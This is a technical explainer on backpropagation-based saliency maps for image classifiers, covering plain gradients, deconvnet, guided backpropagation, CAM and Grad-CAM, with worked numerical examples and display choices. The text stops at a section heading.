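# Saliency maps by backpropagation: gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and related methods

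## What a saliency map is and what it is computed from

A saliency map is an array of numbers laid over an image, each measuring how strongly its location bears on one output of a neural network, such as the score for the class "dog". The array has the same resolution as the image or a coarser one, and software usually shows it as a heatmap on top of the photograph. Many methods compute the map by backpropagation, which starts at the chosen output and works backwards through the network's layers towards the pixels. Engineers make these maps mainly to check a model, because accuracy alone does not show whether a classifier is exploiting artefacts in its data. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that a classifier can reach high accuracy by doing so.

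These terms are not used consistently. Attribution is the broader term and means dividing an output among the parts of any kind of input. A saliency map is the usual way to display an attribution for an image. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names in use, including sensitivity map, pixel attribution map and feature relevance. Some authors use "saliency map" only for the plain gradient, and Montavon and colleagues at one point use "saliency" for the input value itself. In the study of human vision, a saliency map predicts where people will look first in a picture. Researchers check this kind of map against eye-tracking recordings, and it does not use a classifier's output.

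### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters a classifier as 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional networks, which begin by sliding small filters over that grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the values under it by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and writes the sum into a new grid called the feature map. The feature map is high where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and low elsewhere. A ReLU then sets every negative value to zero. Max-pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value from each small window, often 2 by 2. The network records the position of that value, called the pooling switch, for use in the backward pass.

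The network repeats these steps with further filters, applied to feature maps instead of pixels, so a unit in a late layer depends on a large patch of the photograph. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought gradient maps to large image classifiers. Its network had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. The last layer had 1,000 units, one for each class in the ImageNet challenge.

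The raw number at each of those last units is the class score, or logit. A final function, the softmax, turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Suppose three classes have scores of 5, 3 and 0. The first class has a probability of about 88%. If the second score falls from 3 to 0, the first class's probability rises to about 99%, even though its own score has not changed. A derivative of the probability therefore mixes evidence for the class with evidence against the other classes.

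Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for working with scores. They were generating images to raise a class's output, and the images were less clear when they used the probability. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating such images, also reports better results with logits, but notes that the reason may simply be that the softmax is harder to optimise through. That explanation doesn't apply to saliency maps, which involve no optimisation, and the arithmetic of the softmax is reason enough to prefer the logit when the question concerns one class by itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also defines the output to be explained as the target class's logit.

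### Derivatives with respect to weights and to pixels

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the last layer of a network to the first. For example, a single pixel x might feed one hidden unit, h = ReLU(2x − 1), which feeds the score, S = 3h. At x = 1 the unit is active and the score is 3. The derivative of the score with respect to the pixel is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, the product of the slopes of the last step, the active ReLU and the first step. Raising the pixel by 0.01 therefore raises the score by 0.06. At x = 0.4 the input to the ReLU is −0.2, so its output and slope are both zero, which makes the derivative zero.

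A real network has an enormous number of routes from a pixel to a score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) expresses the derivative as a sum over these routes, where each term is the product of the weights and slopes along one route. Backpropagation gets this sum without listing the routes, because it computes one number per unit and reuses that number for everything below. A single backward pass yields the derivative for every pixel. An alternative is to blank out parts of the image one after another and rerun the network each time, but Ancona and colleagues note that this can take hours for a single image.

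Training uses the same procedure to compute a different derivative. It takes the derivative of the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, with respect to each weight, which gives the direction in which to change that weight. A saliency map uses the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. The weights stay fixed, and the derivatives themselves are the result. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, mistakenly describe backpropagation methods as using gradient signals passed "during network training". Maps are normally made after training, and anyone who has the finished model's weights can make one.

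### Why a derivative can stand for importance

The justification starts from the simplest possible classifier, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S = w·x + b

Here x is the image written out as a list of pixel values, w holds one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. Raising pixel i by a small amount changes the score by w_i times that amount, so the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel is w_i. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, therefore strongly affects the score. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) observes that the coefficients of a linear model are thus already an attribution that holds for every input. With images and deep networks, it is hard to claim that a given pixel always contributes in a similar way, so most methods compute an attribution for one image at a time.

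Simonyan and colleagues extended the linear reading to deep networks by approximation. Near a given image x₀, the network's score is roughly w·x + b, where w is now the derivative of the score with respect to the image at x₀. For a network built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, the approximation is exact if the change to the image is too small to turn any unit on or off or change which input max-pooling selects. They took the size of each derivative to show which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and they expected those pixels to lie on the object.

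The linear case does not justify that expectation, though it is reasonable. A linear classifier has the same w for every photograph, so its derivative map is the same whether or not the photograph contains a dog. Any information about the dog's position in a deep network's gradient must come from the pattern of active units and pooling switches that the particular photograph produces.

The reading strains at another point, since "importance" can mean two things. Sensitivity is what a small change to a pixel would do to the score. Contribution is what the pixel, at the value it has, added to the score. Ancona and colleagues, who call these local and global attribution, separate them with an example about money. A model predicts capital in ten years from two investments:

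C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital in the second investment. But if x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the first investment contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second figure, but its total of 115,000 is only correct with 10,000.) Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses their ranking by sensitivity, and both rankings are correct. Similarly, an almost black pixel with a large weight has high sensitivity but contributes very little when measured against a black image.

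A plain gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Montavon and colleagues write that, for a network that detects cars, such a map addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than what makes it a car. Multiplying each derivative by its pixel value brings the map closer to showing contribution, because a pixel then counts only if it is present in the image and the model reacts to it. In a ReLU network without biases, these products add up exactly to the score, but biases break this equality. In the one-pixel example above, the derivative of 6 times the pixel value of 1 gives 6, while the score is 3 because of the bias of −1 inside the ReLU.

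Sensitivity can also miss a contribution entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then stays flat. On the flat part, the derivative is zero even though the input caused the whole rise. A network's response to an edge or texture can flatten in the same way, and the gradient map may then be dark where the evidence is strongest.

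A pixel's contribution depends on what would otherwise have been there. Sarpong and Commey show this with f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), where f equals 1. Each input gets half the credit if the baseline is (0, 0), but the second input gets all of it if the baseline is (1, 0), because only that input differs from the baseline. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, so a claim about contribution is incomplete unless the baseline is specified. The plain gradient needs no baseline because it does not measure contribution.

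### This image, or the model in general

A saliency map shows which parts of a particular image mattered for a particular output. It does not show what the model responds to in general, though people who look at saliency maps often confuse the two.

*Feature Visualization* distinguishes attribution, which studies what part of an example is responsible for the network's response, from feature visualisation, which generates examples of what the network responds to. Montavon and colleagues make much the same distinction, calling the two "explanation" and "interpretation". They are easy to confuse partly because they share their mathematics. Simonyan and colleagues did both in one paper, using the derivative of a class score with respect to the pixels. They computed it once for a real photograph to get a saliency map. They also used it repeatedly to alter an initially blank image, a procedure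 called activation maximisation, to get a picture of the class as the network represents it.

In the linear classifier, w is both the derivative at every image and the pattern to which the score responds most strongly. A deep network's derivative changes from one photograph to the next, so the map for one photograph may not show what the network responds to in general. If the map for a photograph of a boat is brightest on the water, that is evidence that the score for this photograph is sensitive to the water. It does not establish whether the network would detect a boat in an empty sea, or whether its scores for other boats also depend on water. Someone could look for a pattern in the maps for a thousand boats, and Ras and colleagues recommend studying many predictions in this way, but any general conclusion would depend on the choice of photographs as much as on the maps.

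### The main methods and the order of the work

Most of the basic methods appeared between 2010 and 2017. In 2010, David Baehrens and colleagues used local gradients to explain individual decisions of classifiers in general. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the plain gradient to convolutional networks, and Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced the deconvnet for the same networks, which changes the backward rule at each ReLU. Guided backpropagation (2014) changed that rule again. Layer-wise relevance propagation (2015) divides the output score among the units of each layer, working backward through the network. Class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM, both from 2016 (the conference version of Grad-CAM is from 2017), stop at a convolutional layer and give a coarse map. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT followed in 2017. The first two average many gradients, while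 DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline image.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey of such methods that none is free of assumptions, and that a heatmap needs the choices behind it stated alongside. For maps made by backpropagation, the work runs in this order:

1. Choose an output. It is usually the logit of the class that the network predicted, but any class will do, including one that the network rejected.
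2. Choose a backward rule: the true derivative, or one of the altered rules.
3. Choose the layer at which to stop. Going all the way to the pixels gives fine and often noisy detail, while a late convolutional layer gives a few broad patches.
4. Choose a display. Taking absolute values, for instance, hides whether a pixel raised the score or lowered it.
5. Test the map. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations close to their own expectations, at the expense of methods that may reflect the network's behaviour better, so a map that looks right has not yet passed any test.

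## Sending a class score back to the pixels by gradient, deconvnet and guided backpropagation

The plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all propagate a class score back to the pixels. The plain gradient uses the true derivative at every step, while the other two change the rule at each ReLU. This gives cleaner pictures, but their values no longer measure how the score responds to a change in each pixel.

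### The plain gradient map

The linear approximation that Simonyan and colleagues used is a first-order Taylor expansion. It replaces a curved function, close to one point, by the flat surface that touches it there:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w·(x − x₀), where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

The expansion is accurate only for small changes to the photograph x₀. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly defines the map in terms of infinitesimal changes to each pixel independently. Painting over a whole dog changes many pixels by a large amount at once. This would switch many units on and off, and the map does not predict the effect.

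Computing w takes one forward pass, which also records which ReLUs were active, and one backward pass. The backward pass starts with a 1 at the chosen class's unit and a 0 at every other class's unit. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this yields three derivatives for each of 50,176 pixels. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude of the three:

M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

The indices i and j are the pixel's row and column, and k is the colour channel. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue gets a value of 0.7.

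Their classifier based each prediction on ten cropped and mirrored versions of the picture, so they computed a map for each version and averaged the ten maps. Averaging tends to cancel fluctuations peculiar to one crop, so a single backward pass will probably produce a more speckled map than the ones in the 2013 paper.

The method remains the usual starting point. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches it first and warns that the maps tend to be noisy, which later methods address by averaging many gradients. It also describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". That description is looser than the text's own definition, because an important pixel can have a gradient of zero when the response is saturated.

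### From a map to a bounding box

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps find objects by entering the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, which required a box around the object as well as its class. A gradient map does not supply a box directly. It may be bright only on the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, in which case a simple threshold would miss the body. They therefore used the map to start off GraphCut, a segmentation method that splits an image into foreground and background, here by colour:

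1. Fit a model of the foreground colours to the pixels in the top 5% of the saliency map.
2. Fit a model of the background colours to the pixels in the bottom 30%.
3. Run GraphCut to assign every pixel to the foreground or the background.
4. Keep the largest connected patch of foreground and draw a box around it.

Simonyan and colleagues repeated this for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes. Their entry had a top-5 error of 46.4%, the share of test images on which all five guesses failed. The winner, with an error of 29.9%, had trained on boxes, whereas their network had learned only from class labels. Their entry from the year before, which had trained on boxes but used older image features, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

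The 46.4% error includes wrong classes as well as wrong boxes, because a guess had to get both right. On the validation images, the network's top five classes did not include the right one 17.7% of the time. If the rate was similar on the test set, wrong boxes accounted for somewhat under 30 points of the error.

This is decent evidence that large derivatives gather on objects, since the network was trained without object locations. It is weaker evidence about the maps alone, because GraphCut can recover a brown dog on green grass from a fairly poor starting point, and the paper reports no comparison with a cruder starting point, such as a fixed patch in the middle of the picture. The task also gives a map a better score for highlighting the object, even if the classifier was relying on the background and the map should have highlighted that instead.

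### Turning derivatives into a picture

Derivatives can be positive or negative and vary enormously in size, and they must be converted to brightness and colour before they can be shown on a screen. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this conversion can greatly affect the impression a map gives. Two people can therefore compute the same gradient and publish pictures that seem to disagree.

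The first choice is how to merge the colour channels. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, observe that taking the largest magnitude may seem arbitrary, though almost every later paper on saliency maps does so. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes another common method, which is to add the three magnitudes. Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 0.9, 0 and 0, and another has 0.4 in every channel. The first pixel is brighter under the maximum (0.9 against 0.4), but the second is brighter under the sum (1.2 against 0.9).

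*There and Back Again* (2020), which compares ways of merging channels, likens adding the signed values to voting. Derivatives of 0.5 for red and −0.5 for green cancel, so the pixel is black in the saliency map even though the score is highly sensitive to its hue.

The next choice is how to handle the sign of each derivative. The table shows how bright three pixels with derivatives of 3, 0 and −5 appear under different options, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

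| Display | Derivative 3 | Derivative 0 | Derivative −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, divided by the largest | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed values, stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Positive part only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative part only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Diverging colours | medium red | neutral | full blue |

The third pixel is the brightest of the three in the first row but black in the second. The second row also gives more than half brightness to a pixel that has no effect on the score. Llorente and colleagues criticise signed displays for this reason and propose separate positive and negative maps. A diverging colour scale also avoids the problem if its neutral colour is exactly at zero.

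The sign of a pixel's derivative shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score, not whether the pixel is evidence for or against the class. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a white ball on a dark background has positive gradients because brightening the ball makes it stand out more, while a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients because brightening it makes it fade. The ball is the evidence for the class in both photographs. They found that taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, where objects and backgrounds vary widely in colour. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that are always white, they treat a positive gradient as a positive signal for the class.

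Some medical work keeps the gradient's sign because there are only two labels. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) interprets positive gradients as pushing a model's output towards "vessel" and negative ones towards "background". Strictly, however, a negative gradient means that brightening the voxel (a pixel in a 3D scan) would lower the vessel score, and the voxel at its current brightness may still support "vessel".

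Taking the absolute value discards the gradient's sign. Llorente and colleagues measured the effect by blackening pixels in the order given by each map and recording how often the network kept its original prediction. A smaller area under the resulting curve means that the prediction changed sooner. For a ResNet-18 network on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the area was 0.23 with the absolute-value map and 0.11 with the positive map. For a pretrained ConvNeXt network on ten ImageNet classes, the figures were 0.49 and 0.37. Part of this gap follows from the set-up. To a first approximation, darkening a pixel with a positive gradient lowers the score, while darkening one with a negative gradient raises it, and the absolute-value map mixes the two. The experiment shows that the sign helps predict how blackening a pixel affects the score, but not that positive pixels matter more to the network.

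A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so dividing the whole map by the largest value turns almost everything else black. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that an unclipped map can look almost like a single bright dot. The usual remedy is to clip the map by capping values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 50,176 pixels, about 500 then share the maximum brightness, and the viewer can no longer tell which of them had the largest gradient.

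Normalising stretches each map to fill the range from 0 to 1, so a map of tiny derivatives looks as vivid as a map of huge ones. A brighter pixel has a larger value than a darker one in the same map, at least below the cap, but brightness can't be compared between maps. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" look equally strong, a viewer can't tell which score is more sensitive. Researchers also normalise before they compare methods numerically. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes absolute values and rescales every map to the range from 0 to 1, so that its metrics compare where relevance falls and not how large the numbers are. Taking absolute values also discards the signs, so the benchmark doesn't evaluate them.

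Smoothing and thresholding alter a map further. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) took absolute values, blurred each map with a 4 mm kernel, scaled it to its 99th percentile, and then removed everything below the 99th percentile for brain scans or the 95th for natural images. The study used these thresholds because they gave the best scores in nearly all cases, so its results depend on the display settings as well as the method.

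These settings can change a conclusion. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) applied several kinds of post-processing to attributions for heart recordings. For attributions mapped from the standard 12-lead recording to a 3D reconstruction, a scaled version gave the best overlap score, and taking absolute values lowered the rank correlation to −0.07. For attributions left on the 12-lead recording, absolute values worked best.

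Some software also multiplies the map by the image before showing it. This can be justified if the aim is to show contribution, but Smilkov and colleagues point out two side effects. An edge in the photograph can appear in the product even where the gradient has none, and any pixel with an input value of zero vanishes. If zero means black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Many networks, including Simonyan and colleagues', subtract an average image first, so the pixels that vanish are the ones of average colour. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* argues against the multiplication altogether, on the grounds that it artificially improves the picture.

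The simplest safeguard is to display the map in more than one way. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows its maps in absolute value and in diverging colours, and computes rank correlations with and without the sign. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist in which authors state which output they explained and whether they took absolute values or normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded or recoloured the result. One sentence in a caption is enough for this, and readers cannot tell what a bright pixel means without it.

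### The deconvnet

The deconvnet began with a different question. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know what pattern in a photograph had caused a given activation in a middle layer. They treated the backward pass as a reconstruction of each layer from the one above it. Their deconvnet reuses the trained network's own filters and learns nothing itself. It works as follows:

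1. Run the photograph forward through the network and record the pooling switches.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the position that its switch recorded, and put zeros in the rest of the window.
4. Rectify: set every negative value to zero.
5. Filter: convolve the result with the same filters, each flipped vertically and horizontally.
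6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

Step 4 follows from the idea of reconstruction. A feature map has no negative values after its ReLU, so Zeiler and Fergus required the reconstruction to have none either, whereas a derivative can be negative.

They ran the procedure on the nine strongest activations of selected feature maps. The resulting images showed corners and simple combinations of edges and colours in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varied poses in the fifth. For one fifth-layer feature map, the nine photograph patches had little in common, but the deconvnet images showed that the map was responding to grass in the background. As a check, they slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the activity of the feature map that had responded most strongly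 to it. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region the deconvnet had shown.

The images also helped improve an earlier network. They showed that its first layer had little coverage of medium-scale patterns and that its second layer contained artefacts from the coarse spacing of the first-layer filters. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and halved the spacing, and classification improved. Every image still depended on a photograph to supply the switches, and Zeiler and Fergus stress that such images are not samples from the model.

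### Where the deconvnet and the gradient agree

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with ordinary backpropagation, one type of layer at a time, and found that only the ReLU step differs.

A convolution can be checked in one dimension. Suppose that a filter with weights a, b and c computes each output from three neighbouring inputs:

y_j = a·x_(j−1) + b·x_j + c·x_(j+1)

The input x_j affects three outputs. It enters y_(j+1) with weight a, y_j with weight b and y_(j−1) with weight c. If g is the derivative of the score with respect to each output, the chain rule gives:

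∂S/∂x_j = c·g_(j−1) + b·g_j + a·g_(j+1)

This is another convolution with the weights in reverse order, the same flipped filter that the deconvnet uses. In two dimensions, both the rows and the columns are reversed.

The same is true of max-pooling. If a window holds 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, a tiny increase in the 0.9 raises the output by the same amount, and a tiny change to any of the other three does nothing. The derivative therefore sends the whole signal to the position of the 0.9 and zero to the others, as unpooling with a switch does.

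The three methods differ in how they pass the signal back through a ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input on the forward pass, R the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass, and T the signal it sends down. 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Plain gradient: T = 1[z > 0] · R

Deconvnet: T = 1[R > 0] · R

Guided backpropagation: T = 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R

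The plain gradient blocks the signal at units that were off, where the slope is zero. The deconvnet ignores whether a unit was on and blocks negative signals, even at a unit that was active and lowering the score. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the rules in equivalent form, apply all three methods to class logits, and note that all three give the same map in a linear model, which has no ReLUs.

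### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the guided rule in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) because the deconvnet worked badly on their classifier. The classifier had no max-pooling and instead shrank the grid with convolutions that move two pixels at a time. Without pooling there are no switches, which are the only information a deconvnet takes from the photograph once the starting activation is fixed. The deconvnet still produced clear images for the lower layers, because each unit there responds to more or less one pattern. Higher units respond to many variations of a thing, so no single pattern can represent them, and the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for them.

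Springenberg and colleagues therefore kept a signal at a ReLU only if the unit was active and the signal was positive. They discarded negative signals because those correspond to units that reduce the activation under study. The pattern of active units makes the result specific to the photograph, as the missing switches would have done.

To compare the methods fairly, they replaced the trained network's two-pixel strides with 2 by 2 max-pooling, which gave the deconvnet its switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Since the network had not been trained with pooling, they repeated the comparison on one that had, and the guided images were again cleaner. They judged all the results by eye. The experiment shows that guided backpropagation produces sharper pictures, but they did not test whether the highlighted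 pixels affected the activation.

The guided rule also discards some evidence for the class. Suppose one unit lowers the class score and a second unit, below it, suppresses the first. Raising the second unit then raises the score, so the plain gradient gives it a positive signal. Under the guided rule, the signal is set to zero at the first unit because it is negative there, and the second unit gets no credit through that route. A guided map can therefore omit much of the evidence used by a detector that works by ruling out alternatives.

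People still use the method, including on data other than photographs. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to the logits of a network that classifies heart recordings, and presents it as a way to focus on features that positively influence the network's activation.

### The three rules on a small network

A network with two pixels, three hidden units and two classes is enough to separate the rules. It has no biases:

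h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

S_A = 4h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃

S_B = 2h₁ − 3h₂ − h₃

The image has pixel values x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The ReLUs receive 1, 3 and −1 and output 1, 3 and 0. Class A scores 4 − 3 = 1 and class B scores 2 − 9 = −7, so the network predicts A.

On the backward pass, each hidden unit receives a signal equal to the weight that connects it to the chosen class. The table shows which signals each rule lets through.

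| Class and unit | Input to ReLU (z) | Arriving signal (R) | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, h₁ | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, h₂ | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, h₃ | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, h₁ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, h₂ | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, h₃ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step multiplies each surviving signal by that unit's weights on the two pixels, which are (1, −1) for h₁, (1, 1) for h₂ and (−1, 1) for h₃, and adds the results. For class A, this gives:

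Gradient: 4·(1, −1) − 1·(1, 1) = (3, −5)

Deconvnet: 4·(1, −1) + 2·(−1, 1) = (2, −2)

Guided: 4·(1, −1) = (4, −4)

The same steps for class B complete the comparison.

| Method | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, −5) | (−1, −5) |
| Deconvnet | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (4, −4) | (2, −2) |

The gradient maps for the two classes differ, including in the sign of the first pixel. The deconvnet maps are identical. The guided maps differ only in scale, so they too become identical once software normalises them. Dividing each by its largest magnitude gives (1, −1). A viewer could not tell from the guided maps which class each was for, although the network scores the two classes very differently on this image.

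The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both leave out h₂, a unit that lowers both class scores. Much of the difference between the classes here is in how strongly h₂ lowers each score. The deconvnet also passes a signal of 2 back through h₃ for class A, although h₃ was off and added nothing to the score. Because this network has no pooling, the deconvnet map for class A would be (2, −2) for any image.

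Changing a pixel slightly and running the network again shows which maps are derivatives. If x₁ rises from 2 to 2.01, the score for A rises from 1 to 1.03 and the score for B falls from −7 to −7.01. The gradient's values of 3 and −1 predict both changes exactly. The guided values of 4 and 2 predict a rise of 0.04 for A, which is too large, and a rise of 0.02 for B, which has the wrong sign. The deconvnet's value of 2 predicts a rise of 0.02 for both. Neither the guided map nor the deconvnet map is a derivative of the class score, and Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the result "an imputed version" of the gradient. The same check shows whether a map from unfamiliar software contains true gradients, as long as the software has not taken absolute values or rescaled the map.

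The true gradient can also mislead. In a map of its absolute values, the second pixel is the brighter one for both classes, with a magnitude of 5. But brightening that pixel in the image lowers both scores equally, so it has no effect on the choice between them. The difference S_A − S_B has a derivative of (4, 0), so only the first pixel affects the choice. Llorente and colleagues proposed "active" maps for this kind of case, which keep a pixel only if its derivative is larger for the predicted class than for every other class. The derivative of the difference is the better one to map when the question is why the network chose A over B.

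The classes agree exactly here because the example is so small. In a large network, many active units receive positive signals, in proportions that differ between classes. Even so, Nie and colleagues found that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps for VGG-16, a widely used classifier, stayed almost the same whichever class logit they started from. They attribute this to the blocking of negative signals, together with the small filters of convolutional networks.

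*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) changes the ReLU rule in a different way. It keeps negative signals but replaces the gate of 1 or 0 with a number in between, which depends on how far the unit's input was from zero. It softens max-pooling similarly and leaves the forward pass unchanged. One version of the gate uses Φ(z/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the softness. This is how often the unit would be on if its input varied a little. With σ = 1, the gates in the small network are about 0.84, 1.00 and 0.16, and the maps become roughly (2.0, −4.0) for class A and (−1.2, −4.8) for class B. The two classes remain distinct and every sign matches the gradient's, although these maps are not derivatives of the score either.

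In their own evaluation on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the gradient with their rule in four procedures. This improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons on measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. Their map is identical to the plain gradient if ReLUs and max-pooling keep their hard gates.

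## Stopping at a convolutional layer with CAM, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation gives sharp pictures that barely change with the chosen class. A map can depend far more on the class if the backward pass stops at a convolutional layer near the end of the network. The map is then coarse, because it has only one value for each cell of that layer's grid.

Units in late convolutional layers respond to features that help distinguish classes, such as the dog faces that Zeiler and Fergus found. These layers also preserve position, because an activation at the top left of a feature map comes from around the top left of the photograph. In many networks, the fully connected layers that follow mix all the positions together. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) therefore expected the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between class information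 and spatial detail.

Any such map relies on the assumption that a cell in the late grid represents the pixels at the same relative position in the photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this "a huge leap of trust" but considers it tolerable, because each unit depends only on a limited patch of the photograph, its receptive field. That patch is usually much larger than the area the cell covers in the finished map.

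### CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, needs a network with a particular ending. Global average pooling replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its mean. One fully connected layer then computes every class score as a weighted sum of those means. Let A^k_ij be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z the number of cells in the grid, and w_k^c the weight that connects feature map k to class c. Without the bias, the class score is:

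S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same score is also:

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij M^c_ij, where M^c_ij = Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij

M^c is the class activation map. Its mean over all the cells equals the class score, so the map divides the score exactly among the cells. CAM doesn't need a backward pass, because the weights are already in the last layer. The only approximate step is going from cells to pixels.

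Several popular networks of the time ended in fully connected layers instead, so Zhou and colleagues rebuilt them. They cut each network off after a late convolutional layer, added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 feature maps, global average pooling and a softmax layer, and fine-tuned the result on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. These changes raised the share of validation images whose top-ranked class was wrong from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, an older network. Adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%.

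Average pooling should also encourage the network to respond to the whole object, because every part it fails to detect lowers the mean. With max-pooling over the whole grid, the network can get a high score from the object's most distinctive part alone. Zhou and colleagues trained the GoogLeNet network with each type of pooling. The two versions classified about equally well, but the average-pooling version located objects slightly better, with an error of 56.4% against 57.8%.

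### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other endings. Such a network has no single weight between a feature map and a class, so Grad-CAM uses an average gradient in its place:

1. Run the photograph forward and keep the feature maps of the chosen convolutional layer, after its ReLU.
2. Send the class score, before the softmax, back to those feature maps, using the true derivative at every step.
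3. Average the derivatives over each feature map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
5. Set negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring cells.

Steps 3 to 5 in symbols are:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

The weight α_k^c measures how the score responds to a uniform change in feature map k. If every cell rose by a tiny amount ε, the score would rise by about Z · α_k^c · ε. The weight can hide large differences between the effects of individual cells.

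On a network built for CAM there are no differences to hide. The formula for S_c gives the same derivative at every cell:

∂S_c/∂A^k_ij = w_k^c / Z

The average of identical numbers is that number, so α_k^c is also w_k^c / Z. Before step 5, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by Z. On a 14 by 14 grid, every value is 196 times smaller, but normalising the map for display removes this factor.

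Step 5 removes cells that lower the class score overall. Selvaraju and colleagues expected those cells to belong to objects of other classes. To test the step, they used maps made with and without it to draw boxes around objects. Leaving it out raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%, by far the largest effect of any design choice they tested apart from the deconvnet's backward rule. Taking the maximum of the gradients in step 3 instead of the mean left the error almost unchanged, at 59.96%.

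Grad-CAM can also explain outputs other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for the words of a caption and for answers to questions about a picture. When they asked a question-answering model about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted its red base and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. They also used the method to diagnose bias in a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses.

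### The choice of layer and the coarse grid

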